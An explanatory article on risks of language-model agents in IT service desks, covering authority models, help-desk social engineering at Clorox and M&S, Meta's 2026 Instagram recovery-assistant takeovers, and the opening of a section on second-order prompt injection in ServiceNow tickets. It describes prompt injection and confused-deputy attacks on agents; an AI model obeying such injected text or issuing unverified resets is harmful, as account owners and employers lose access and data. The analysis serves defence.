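# Risks of deploying language model agents in IT service management

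## What agents do on an IT service desk, and whose authority they use

IT service management (ITSM) is the organised handling of an organisation's IT requests, faults, changes and access, usually on one ticketing platform. Employees send their requests to the service desk, or help desk, which can be a team or a system. Each request or fault is recorded in a ticket, which contains text from the person who raised it and the staff who worked on it. Companies now give some of this work to agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions through software tools. A service desk agent can reset passwords or give people access to folders. It needs rights in the systems that hold those passwords and folders, and many of the risks depend on where those rights come from.

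### Four kinds of ticket and three systems

Most of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used framework for ITSM. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* reprints the definitions from the 2026 version. An incident is a fault, such as a laptop that will not start, and the aim is to restore "normal service operation as quickly as possible". A service request is a user's standard order, such as one for a monitor or a licensed program. A change alters the service itself, as when engineers replace a mail server. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines a change request as a formal proposal, and under ITIL somebody must assess the risk and authorise the change before it goes ahead.

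The remaining type is the access request, in which a user asks for rights to an account, an application or a folder. ITIL's 34 practices don't include a separate one for access requests, and a desk may treat them as service requests. They deserve their own name because mistakes with them stay hidden. Someone who receives too much access has no reason to complain, whereas a laptop's owner calls again if staff apply the wrong fix.

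In practice, the types overlap. An employee who reports that a budget file will not open has reported an incident, but the fix may be to give them access. ServiceNow, a US company that sells one of the main ticketing platforms, has built its first-level agent to propose or submit the matching order when an incident turns out to be a request.

A service desk handles tickets using three systems, and a single access request can involve all of them. The ticketing platform holds the records, the approvals, a catalogue of items employees can order and a library of help articles. The identity provider, for example Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, holds the accounts, checks logins and records what each account may do. The document store, often Microsoft's SharePoint, holds the files and the list of who may open them.

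### From scripted chatbots to agents

*Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) describes the routine of around 2021, in which a user submitted a ticket and a member of the IT team eventually picked it up and fixed the problem. Many businesses first brought AI into this process as a basic chatbot. A scripted chatbot can follow only paths written in advance. It matches a question to a menu entry, shows an article or opens a form, and hands over to staff when nothing matches. This made such chatbots frustrating but fairly safe, since a reviewer could read the whole script.

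An agent receives a task and a set of tools, and chooses each step based on what it has read so far. Ward calls these steps "independent, sequential actions". Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, distinguishes its agents from standard chatbots in the same way, and says its agents can, for example, request time off and retrieve pay information. Nobody writes out an agent's possible sequences of steps beforehand, so reviewers can't check them all. Firm limits on what the agent does therefore have to come from its tools and access rights.

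ServiceNow's main product of this kind is the L1 IT Service Desk AI Specialist, where L1 means first-level support for routine problems. Juergen Lindner of ServiceNow announced it in February 2026, and the company made it available in the spring. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring AI Workforce*, it consists of many smaller agents that classify tickets, diagnose problems, look for solutions, update the requester and escalate. In March it handled two areas, general inquiries and laptop trouble. ServiceNow's *ITSM* release notes list an agent for SharePoint access problems in June and another in August for Okta lockouts and failures of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The August release also included AI that fills in the risk questionnaire for a proposed change and shows its reasoning beside each answer so that a change manager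 can correct it.

The first-level agent searches help articles, past incidents and the catalogue, and asks the requester for missing details. It then scores its own proposed answer. If the score is high, it goes ahead, and if not, it searches further or reassigns the ticket to staff, along with a record of what it tried. Companies can run it in "autopilot", where it posts resolutions directly, or in "copilot", where a person approves them first. The score reflects the quality of the answer and doesn't verify who is asking, so the answer to an impostor's request for a password reset may score high because the request matches a help article.

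ServiceNow has given two conflicting accounts of how the agent gets its tickets. Lindner wrote that the agent watches the queue and assigns itself the tickets it can resolve. ServiceNow's *Getting started with AI workers*, from March, says that the agent cannot assign itself tasks and that administrators must assign it tickets by hand or by rule, as they would for any other user. The difference matters because an assignment rule is one way a cautious company can keep sensitive tickets away from the agent.

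In October ServiceNow added a simpler product called Flow, which handles password resets, account unlocks and access requests that employees send in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Gillin (2026) reports in *ServiceNow launches conversational interface to its service desk* that an IT manager can turn a solution staff have found into an automated workflow with one click. Kovar (2026), in *ServiceNow’s AI-Powered Flow Service Desk Aims To Open Midmarket Opportunities*, gives October 6 as the starting date for existing North American customers, with a worldwide release planned for later in the quarter. Flow is meant partly for midsize companies that have never bought ITSM software and may have few formal approval rules for an agent to follow. ServiceNow's competitors include Freshworks and IBM, according to BizTech's *Autonomous Service* (2026), and an analyst at Forrester found that most adopters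 of Freshworks' AI features were still early in their use of them.

The published performance figures are claims by vendors and their customers. Fortune (2026) repeats ServiceNow's statement that the agent resolves cases on the company's own desk 99% faster than staff do, but that figure doesn't show how many of the answers were right. Lindner said AI handled 90% of first-level tickets on that desk. By its spring conference, ServiceNow was claiming more than 90% of "employee IT requests", which is a larger category. Docusign's 90% is a target. The city of Raleigh reports that 98% of employee requests are "deflected", meaning they never reach staff, but this can include requests that employees gave up on. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, told BizTech that agents suit bounded, repeatable and well-documented requests but are not ready for ambiguous or high-risk ones, and that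 many tickets only look routine at first.

### One request: the finance folder

Suppose a marketing employee who is planning a campaign asks the service desk for access to the finance department's budget folder. The finance director owns the folder, and company policy lets people outside finance read it if he agrees. Her request goes through six steps before she can open the folder.

The agent first *reads* the ticket. It has to work out that this is an access request, which folder she means, and whether she needs to edit the files or only see them. Free-text requests are often vague about these details, and a common shortcut is to copy all the access a colleague has accumulated over the years. Saviynt's *ServiceNow Agentic AI Assisted Access Requests by Protiviti* describes a product by the consultancy Protiviti that avoids both problems by translating a manager's plain description into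 a defined role.

Next the agent *identifies the requester*. If she wrote from the company chat, the identity provider has already checked her login, and the agent only has to look up her account. Phone calls and messages from people who have lost their logins come without that check, so the agent needs other proof or has to pass the ticket to staff.

The agent *checks entitlement* by comparing her department and job with the policy, and finds that she may read the folder if the owner approves. Budibase's *Shared Mailbox Access Request*, a template for a very similar task, has the agent look up the requester, refuse requests from outsiders or for forbidden kinds of access, and notify the mailbox owner when the policy requires approval. The template gives the model these rules as written instructions, which are a weaker guarantee than a check in ordinary program code because the model might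 not follow them.

The agent can then *obtain approval* by finding the director, sending him the request with the reason, and waiting. In a demonstration that Gillin describes, Flow works out whether a request needs approval and asks a manager for it. Companies can also leave the step out. An agent in ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Manage Microsoft 365 group members agentic* adds people to email distribution groups. Approval by a designated group is on by default, but an administrator can switch it off, which may be reasonable for a mailing list but would be a poor choice for the budget folder. Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a buyer's guide from December 2026, omits approval from its description of "autonomous resolution", which consists of understanding the request, verifying identity and entitlement, acting, and confirming.

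Once the director agrees, the agent *grants* access, typically by adding her account to a group whose members can read the folder. It has to pick the right group, since a broader one might also give her access to the payroll files. Finally, it *logs* who asked, who approved, what changed and which account made the change. ServiceNow's first-level agent records each search and step so that staff can later reconstruct what happened. The account recorded as making the change depends on whose authority the agent uses.

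### Three ways to hold authority

One set of rules determines which employees may start an agent, and the account the agent runs under determines what it can then read and change. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* warns customers not to confuse the two.

Under delegated authority, the agent acts with the rights of the person using it. This is ServiceNow's default, and Workday's *Agent Security* calls its version "delegate mode". Microsoft also limits SharePoint agents to each user's own permissions. In the example, the agent could file the marketing employee's request but could not open the folder, because she cannot open it herself. Granting her access would require the rights of someone who controls the folder. Delegation protects less when the user has broad rights, because an agent that an administrator starts gets an administrator's rights. ServiceNow therefore lets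 the agent's builder restrict which of the user's roles the agent may inherit.

Delegation helps accountability because every action can be traced to a person, but that person may never have seen the action. Unless the log also records the agent's part, a change the agent made looks the same as one the employee made by hand. King and Mendis (2026), in *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, describe how their own company addresses this problem. Their agent works through the user's ServiceNow identity, and a person reviews and approves every operation that writes data.

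The second arrangement gives the agent its own account, called an agent identity, with its own rights and log entries. ServiceNow recommends it only for specific needs, chiefly when the task takes rights that the user lacks. The agent can then complete the task even if someone with lower rights started it. Service desks often need this, because people go to them for things they cannot give themselves. But the employee's lack of rights no longer blocks the request, so whether she gets the folder depends on the agent's checks and any approval step around it. The log shows more clearly who acted, and Workday lists unique identities and auditable activity logs among the benefits of its framework. The log must still tie each action to the ticket behind it, and a person must be accountable for the agent. Some products combine the two arrangements. For example, an IT operations agent from Microsoft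 has its own permissions and asks for temporary access on a user's behalf when those are not enough.

A shared service account is the oldest and weakest of the three. It belongs to no one person, and several programs or agents log in with it. Its rights tend to grow until they cover whatever any of those programs needs. If the marketing employee's access were wrong, the log would record that the service account had opened the folder, and investigators would have to work out from other records which agent had used it and for whom. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a milder version, in which agents that start automatically, without a user, run in a system session with roles limited by ServiceNow.

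### How the request can go wrong, and the usual defences

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in a ticket, document or web page. In the example, a line in an attachment to the ticket might lead the agent to treat the director's approval as already given. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traced the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, without the strict separation between commands and data that a database can enforce, so he thinks a complete fix may never come.

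David C prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a program with high rights that is led to use them for someone with lower rights. The agent would be a confused deputy if its own account could open the budget folder and the attachment got it to do so for an employee who could not. This would be privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that one was not granted, because she could then read the budget without anyone's approval. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises companies to limit the damage instead, and to keep models out of tasks where the companies cannot accept the remaining risk.

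ServiceNow's list of fixes for the first-level agent shows how delegating authority can go wrong without limiting the rights that come with it. The component that submits catalogue orders used to run with every role of the session that had called it, so a prompt injection could have placed orders with a privileged user's rights. The component now runs with only two service desk roles. ServiceNow lists the problem as a defect and does not mention an attack.

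That repair applies least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the rights its task needs. An agent that handles the budget folder might be able to add readers to it and do nothing else in the document store. David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied to the marketing employee's ticket, the rule would stop the injection, because the agent could do no more than she could. It would also stop the agent from granting her any new access, so a desk that adopts the rule needs a separate component that never reads her text to make the change after approval.

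Supervised execution requires a person to confirm each action before the agent carries it out, whereas autonomous execution does not. Here, a member of staff would see the proposed change to the folder's permissions and have to confirm it before it took effect. ServiceNow lets customers require supervised execution for individual tools. Microsoft advises users of its operations agent to begin in review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone on the kinds of task where they consistently approve its proposals. Good proposals on ordinary tickets are some evidence of competence, but little evidence of how the agent will handle a ticket written to deceive it.

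Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or carries out a sensitive action may not also approve it. If an agent grants access to the budget folder, the finance director therefore has to approve the change. The rule is harder to apply when the director also uses an agent. If he has it approve his pending requests, and the same agent then changes the permissions, he will appear in the log as the approver and the agent as the executor, although the agent did both.

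## How attackers deceive human help desks

Agents that reset passwords are taking over account recovery, the job of restoring access for someone who has lost a password or login device. Attackers have long deceived the staff who do this job, a kind of deception that security specialists call social engineering. An impostor only has to pass whatever check the desk uses in place of a login. An agent could sometimes be fooled and still be an improvement on staff, so it matters how often and how badly staff go wrong. Attacks on two large companies give some idea.

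### Clorox

In August 2023 an attacker entered the network of Clorox, a US maker of bleach and other household products. Cognizant, an IT services company that Clorox had used for more than a decade, ran the service desk that Clorox employees called when they lost a password. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint in detail. The account of the calls below is Clorox's allegation, which no court has yet tested at trial. Clorox says it has recordings, and Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the complaint contains three partial transcripts.

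According to the complaint, Clorox had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without verifying their identity. From January 2023, staff had to use MyID, a Clorox tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, they had to ask for the caller's username and the name of the caller's manager. They also had to email the employee and the manager about the reset, which would have given the real employee a chance to object.

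Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023, staff did none of this. A caller posing as an employee asked for a new password. He also lacked the password for Clorox's private network, and staff gave him both. He then said that his MFA wasn't working, and staff reset that too. In further calls that day, he got more resets and had staff change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. After using the account to study the network, the attacker targeted a second employee, who worked in IT security and whose account had privileged access. He got that person's MFA reset in the same way.

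If Clorox's account is right, MFA did not protect the company because the same help desk could reset both the password and the second factor, and did so without asking for evidence of the caller's identity.

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Its sales volume was 6% lower over the following six months. It is claiming $380 million in damages, plus punitive damages. According to SecurityWeek, the $380 million consists of $49 million for repairing the damage and hundreds of millions for business interruption. Clorox has also received $100 million from its insurers.

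Cognizant rejects the blame. Its spokesman, Jeff DeMarrais, told CRN that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system" (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). He said Cognizant provided a narrow set of help desk services, performed them reasonably and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The statement doesn't cover what staff asked the caller. DeMarrais has a point that a company's defences shouldn't fail after a few bad resets, though that would not excuse the resets.

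In March 2026 the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's suit against Cognizant continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The companies' 2013 contract limited the damages Clorox could recover, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. Because of those exceptions, the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this early stage, as the law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, but Clorox still has to prove the claim.

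### Marks & Spencer

The best evidence about the attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) comes from the company itself, but it gives little detail about how the attackers got in. *Oral evidence* (2025), from the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, records the testimony that M&S chairman Archie Norman gave on July 8, 2025. He said the attackers entered on April 17 through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details, he said, rather than simply asking for a new password. A third party was also involved in the entry. M&S noticed the intruders on April 19 and told the public on April 22.

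Norman said that a third party was part of the point of entry, but neither he nor the two colleagues beside him mentioned a help desk or a phone call. The Star's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by third-party impersonation* (2025) was more specific, reporting that the attackers had impersonated one of the retailer's third-party users. In May, the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* had reported a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that criminals attacking British retailers were impersonating IT help desks.

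Ellison and Whitehouse wrote in the NCSC post *Incidents impacting retailers* that the press was discussing whether attackers had targeted help desks to obtain resets, and that the NCSC could not yet tell whether the retail attacks were linked. Norman's remark about passwords is consistent with a help desk having been deceived, but his testimony doesn't establish that one was.

Norman estimated that the attack cost M&S £300 million in lost profit before insurance and other recoveries, about a third of the £870 million profit with which the company had entered the year. M&S was losing roughly £10 million for each week that its online shop was down. According to DIGIT, it expected to claim back more than a third of the total from insurers. Norman refused to say whether M&S had paid a ransom. M&S caused part of the disruption itself by shutting down systems to contain the attackers, and it then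 needed months to rebuild them.

M&S chairman Archie Norman denied that the company had left a back door open. He said that about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and that an attacker had "only to be lucky once" with one of them. An impostor calling a large help desk has the same advantage, because they can hang up on a careful employee and try another.

### What the advisories recommend

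Press reports have linked both attacks to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving help desks, but SecurityWeek calls the group's role at Clorox unconfirmed, and Norman told Parliament that M&S did not know who the attackers were. He did believe that a ransomware operation called DragonForce had taken part. This section discusses Scattered Spider mainly because governments have described its methods.

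The US agencies FBI and CISA give the fullest description in *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with partners in Canada, Australia and the UK. The earlier version described criminals who posed as IT staff to trick employees, and a July 2025 update adds that they also pose as employees to trick IT staff. They call several times, first to learn what a help desk requires for a reset, and later to collect those details and make the request. They also draw on social media, commercial databases and leaked data. A caller who fails a check may therefore have called mainly to find out what the check is.

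Attackers who gather an employee's personal details in advance can deceive help desk staff who follow the rules. HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, described such attacks in *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (April 2024). The callers claimed to work in finance roles and gave the personal details that the desks used to verify identity, including part of a social security number. They said their phones were broken and persuaded staff to register a new device for multi-factor authentication, then used the access to divert payments. HC3 noted that nobody had publicly attributed these attacks to Scattered Spider.

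The help desks HC3 describes asked callers identity questions and got correct answers, while Clorox alleges that its desk asked nothing. Even if the desk had asked Clorox's fallback questions, they might not have stopped a prepared caller, since a manager's name and a username are fairly easy to discover.

HC3's main remedy is to call the employee back on the phone number already on record. This is one way to confirm a request through a separate channel, meaning one the requester did not choose. HC3 also suggests contacting the employee's supervisor, and reports that some hospitals make employees come to the desk in person. It warns that an impostor may claim to be too busy to take the call, so the desk must refuse any reset it has not confirmed.

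A call-back works only if the number reaches the real employee. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to its own SIM cards, so a call-back would reach the attacker. A help desk can also introduce a wrong number itself. Clorox's staff allegedly changed the number in an employee's MFA settings on August 11, and if they had used those settings for call-backs, every later call would have gone to the impostor. The number should come from a record that the desk cannot edit, such as the personnel file, and a recent change to it should prompt further checks. Asking a supervisor avoids both problems, but it takes longer and doesn't work when the supervisor is away.

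MFA resets need stricter rules than password resets, because whoever registers a new device can keep logging in. HC3 recommends that companies accept new registrations only from a trusted network or a device that meets company rules, and that they stop sending login codes by text message. The FBI and CISA recommend forms of MFA that fake login pages cannot capture. These help against other attacks, but do little if the help desk replaces the employee's device with the attacker's.

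Ellison and Whitehouse advise companies to review how their help desks authenticate people before a reset, especially for highly privileged accounts. At Clorox, a stricter rule for resetting the IT security employee's account might have confined the attacker to the first, ordinary account. This advice is not binding, although some regulated companies have legal duties regarding MFA.

### Staff and agents as targets

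Neither attack involved an agent, so a comparison between agents and human staff has to be inferred from how the attacks worked. The best argument for agents comes from Clorox's complaint. Clorox says it updated its rules in January 2023 and that its service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week, yet by August staff were allegedly resetting credentials without asking a single question. Software that cannot issue a reset until an identity check succeeds would have refused every reset the attacker requested. It would also have sent the notification emails. When a company tightens its rules, such software applies them everywhere at once, with no retraining.

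This consistency comes from the program code around the model, since a caller may be able to persuade the model to ignore a rule that exists only as a written instruction. A simple self-service tool would be just as consistent, and Clorox already had one, called MyID. According to Clorox, the attacker bypassed it by phoning people who could reset passwords without it.

Applying a weak check consistently also does not make it stronger. The callers in HC3's alert knew the answers, so an agent asking the same questions would have let them in too, at any hour.

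Attackers can hurry or embarrass human staff more easily than an agent. BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack*, a short security note, observes that help desks are under pressure to please callers and close tickets fast, which attackers can use to get around controls. An agent doesn't get tired or cut calls short because the queue is long. But developers train language models to be helpful, and a model may accept a plausible story about a broken phone as readily as a kind colleague would. A company can also recreate the time pressure by tuning its agent to close tickets quickly and pass few to staff, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid slow checks.

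It is less clear whether an agent would be better than a person at noticing suspicious callers. Experienced staff may notice something that no rule mentions, such as a caller who has lost every means of logging in but won't take a call-back. Clorox argues that the MFA complaint should have been a warning sign, which the person on the phone allegedly missed. An agent may miss such signs too. HC3 warns that attackers may use AI to imitate voices, which makes voice a less reliable clue for both staff and agents. Software is better than people at counting, and a daily limit on resets per account would have caught the repeated requests that Clorox describes, provided the system kept a record across conversations.

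The strongest argument against agents is that attackers can test deceptions on them at scale. A member of staff takes one call at a time, and colleagues differ, so a story that fools one may fail with another. Each failed call also takes up the attacker's time and may lead staff to warn each other. An agent can hold many conversations at once, so attackers can test different approaches automatically and with little effort. An approach that works on one copy will probably work on others, including those at other companies that use the same product with similar settings. Attackers might even practise on their own copy, without the target's limits on attempts. The Instagram takeovers through Meta's account-recovery assistant in 2026 showed that the danger is real.

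Whether an agent is safer than a human help desk depends on how it verifies callers. If code refuses every reset until the employee confirms it through a separate channel, a persuasive caller gains little by fooling the model, and the agent should be safer than the desk described in Clorox's complaint. If the model decides whether a caller sounds genuine, or relies on personal details that criminals can buy, one successful deception could give attackers access to many accounts before anyone notices, probably more than a human desk would expose on a bad day.

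Staff can ask a supervisor about a doubtful request, and an agent can hand one to staff, although an impostor's request may look too routine to escalate. An attacker can also exploit the handover, because a caller who fails the agent's check can ask for a human, and whoever picks up the ticket may assume that the agent has already verified the caller. Staff who take over a recovery request therefore need to see which checks the caller failed, and need the same confirmation before they reset anything.

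## Meta's account-recovery assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool. The tool served the public rather than employees, but it handled account recovery, which agents on employee service desks are also taking on. The software itself sent the attackers what they needed, whereas the Clorox case involved a contractor's human staff, who, Clorox alleges, never asked the caller for proof of identity.

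### From launch to shutdown

Meta first described its AI support assistant in December 2025, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The company was testing the assistant on Facebook, and account recovery was one of the intended uses. It also said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and locations, and that people recovering an account could now submit a selfie video as extra proof of identity.

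The wider rollout began on March 19, 2026, when Meta (2026) promised users "a solution — not just a suggestion". On Facebook, the assistant could reset passwords and change settings for users who asked, and Meta planned to add such actions on Instagram later. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. Instagram account recovery through the assistant was therefore at an early stage when the attackers found it.

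Meta reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach occurred on April 17 and that it discovered the breach on May 31, just over six weeks later. Misuse may have begun earlier. Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to a report by the news site 404 Media cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

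The attack became public when instructions for it spread on Telegram over the last weekend of May. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported that attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the old Obama White House account and the account of a senior US Space Force official. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed that what they had taken was worth more than half a million dollars. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, victims said they had no way to take their problem to a human.

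Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attack. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites a TechCrunch report that sales of stolen usernames continued after that, although the thieves could have taken those names earlier.

### Counting the victims

On June 5 Meta began notifying state attorneys general. The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta reports 37 affected users in that state. It counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no second login factor, and whose account an unauthorised person had "likely" entered.

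Meta calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of those people may have been the real owners. Someone who forgot their password in May and used the tool legitimately could look much like a victim in Meta's records. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the national total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) instead presents the total as a minimum, stating that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people.

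*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, The New York Times, 2026) reports a larger number from internal Meta documents. According to the documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed more than 3,500 usernames. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Attackers may have reset those accounts' passwords but failed to log in because of a second factor, which would explain the difference between the two totals. The changed usernames also suggest a minimum for the number of accounts taken over, since legitimate account recovery doesn't change the username.

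The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound, but it covers only Instagram takeovers that Meta could identify. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on June 12, Meta warned that attackers might also have entered connected Facebook and Threads accounts. Attackers could also access private messages, so the attack may have exposed people who never lost an account. On an employee service desk, one wrong reset could do more damage, because a single login at the identity provider often opens a person's email, files and business applications.

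### The check that failed

A locked-out user could ask Meta's tool to email them a password reset link. Before sending it, the system should have checked that the address the user gave matched the one on the account, and refused if it didn't. According to Meta, because of a bug, the system did not properly verify this and sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Whoever received a link could choose a new password.

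Videos of the attack show the assistant sending a one-time code to the new address. The code proves only that the requester can read that mailbox, not that they own the account. A help desk would make the same mistake if it verified a suspicious call by ringing back on a number the caller had just supplied.

### Persuasion or a bug

Much of the early coverage described attackers talking the chatbot into helping them. In *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), Reuters wrote that the chatbot had been "persuaded" to reset credentials and cited experts who considered this a kind of prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to trickery as human support staff. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) expected Meta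 to block this particular tactic but thought there were many others, which nobody could block as a class, because chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application".

Meta blames ordinary software. It wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

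No published evidence shows that the model resisted the attackers' requests or had a rule against sending resets to unfamiliar addresses, so they may not have needed to persuade it. The request in the best-known video is short and polite, with no elaborate cover story. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and he seems right. The attackers openly asked a recovery tool to recover an account, rather than hiding an instruction in material that the model was supposed to treat as data, and the tool had no reliable way to verify that the account was theirs.

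The method spread easily, which also points to a bug, because a missing check lets everyone through while tricks that depend on wording tend to work only some of the time. But this is weak evidence, since a very compliant model would have looked the same from outside.

Meta's explanation fits the known facts better, but it comes from the company's lawyers, and Meta has not published the conversations or code that would confirm it. The explanation also excuses Meta less than it seems to. In the same letter, the lawyers write that the vulnerability was in an "AI-assisted account recovery system" and that disabling the tool took the faulty code out of use. This suggests that the code was there to support the assistant, in which case launching the assistant exposed users to the bug. A tool that accepts any address a stranger types is safe only if another component checks the address, and Meta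 was responsible for making sure that one did. The lawyers don't explain how the bug got through testing or why Meta took six weeks to notice the misuse.

Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", a description that fits either theory. That makes the recovery system a confused deputy, since it could reset anyone's password and did so for people who had no right to the account.

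### Why a check outside the model would have held

Ordinary program code could handle every reset and send links only to the address on the account, with no way for the model to change or skip this check. If Meta is right about the cause, this is the check that failed, and a working version would have stopped the attack. If the attackers instead persuaded the model to request a reset to their own address, the code would still have blocked it.

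This also answers part of Schneier's objection. He is probably right that no filter can catch every way of manipulating a chatbot, but each manipulation has to end in a request to send a reset somewhere, and the code can check that request without relying on the preceding conversation.

The account's contact details need the same protection. Several reports describe attackers asking the assistant to link a new email address to the victim's account. If an agent can do that on request, the attacker's address becomes the one on file and the later comparison succeeds. A change of address therefore needs its own confirmation, for example through the old address. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested giving the model no access to reset credentials, so that it could not pass one to an attacker even if the first check failed.

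A strict rule shuts out some honest users, because people who need account recovery have often lost access to the old mailbox as well as the password and cannot receive a link sent there. Krebs quotes a security blog's complaint that regaining a locked Instagram account can take weeks, and Meta built the assistant partly to spare users such waits. Users who have lost the old mailbox need another way to prove the account is theirs, but location is poor proof. Engadget, citing the news site Neowin, reports that the attackers had to make their location appear to match the victim's, which they evidently managed to do.

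Employers have better ways to verify identity than Meta does. A consumer platform may know a user only through details the user entered, while an employer has a personnel file and a manager who knows the employee, and can ask the employee to come to the service desk in person. The desk can therefore refuse unverified resets and still help employees who have lost every usual way to prove their identity, provided it keeps enough staff to do so.

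### Accounts with a second factor

The best evidence suggests that MFA protected the accounts that had it. Meta says an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled a second factor. According to Krebs, the attackers who released the video said the same. Krebs concluded that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of MFA Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. The agreement between Meta and the attackers carries some weight because Meta had an interest in playing down the attack and the attackers had an interest in exaggerating it.

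A few reports suggested that attackers also took over accounts with a second factor. Android Authority reported that the researcher Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta employee, said someone had taken over a secondary account of hers after Meta announced the fix, even though the account had a second factor. It is unconfirmed whether the attacker used Meta's tool. The account had a four-letter username, and thieves have long stolen such names by other means, including bribing phone company insiders to transfer a victim's number. Engadget corrected its story on June 10 to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with a second factor but had not got into them. Meta's figure of 20,225 doesn't show whether any such accounts were taken over, because the company counted only accounts without a second factor.

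It is also unconfirmed whether any attackers used faked selfie videos. Meta offered selfie videos as an optional proof of identity, so attackers could conceivably have faked one, but neither Meta's notices nor Krebs's report mentions this. The bug Meta describes would have made a fake unnecessary in at least some cases.

The second factor helped because the attackers could not use the tool to remove it, whereas the caller at Clorox allegedly had the help desk reset it. A company that lets an agent reset passwords can limit the damage if the agent is deceived by giving it no means of changing second factors. This does not protect accounts that have only a password, which were the ones attackers took at Meta.

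### After the shutdown

Meta cancelled unused reset links the tool had issued and made affected users authenticate again. It told Nebraska's attorney general that it would repair the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system verifies an email address against existing account information before starting any reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. A week later, Meta said in its notice to users that it had fixed the bug and that the tool was off.

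According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to leave all its products on and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Some coverage implied a broader shutdown. The experiment may well be the recovery tool that Meta's letter calls High Touch Support, but the published material doesn't connect the two. The wider support assistant apparently stayed available.

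In the same article, Meta defended its approach by saying that automated support agents had helped 30% more US and Canadian users recover hacked accounts in 2025. The figure is poor evidence that the tool attackers misused was effective. Meta had published a similar figure in December 2025, when it was only testing the support assistant, and had credited several changes, including clearer recovery options and better device recognition. It described the increase as relative and did not give the underlying success rate.

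It is unclear whether the Instagram recovery tool has returned. Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch, but an undated Meta product page still advertises the support assistant for password resets. In August 2026, Meta also began opening an AI support assistant to all outside developers who build on its platform. It answers questions about topics such as permissions and business verification (Meta, 2026).

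Stone said in June that Meta was notifying regulators. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty or a formal investigation over the takeovers since then, and no court ruling on them is known.

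## Hidden instructions in ServiceNow tickets

The attackers at Meta asked the recovery tool directly for what they wanted, but an attacker can also file a ticket and wait for someone with more rights to have an agent read it. AppOmni, a company that sells security software for cloud applications, showed in November 2025 that this worked on Now Assist, ServiceNow's family of AI features. Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's security research, calls the technique second-order prompt injection. The name echoes an older kind of database attack and refers to the delay between storing the harmful text in a record and somebody else's software processing it. In Costello's version, the agent that reads the text can also pass the work to an agent with more powerful tools.

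### Whose rights the agents used

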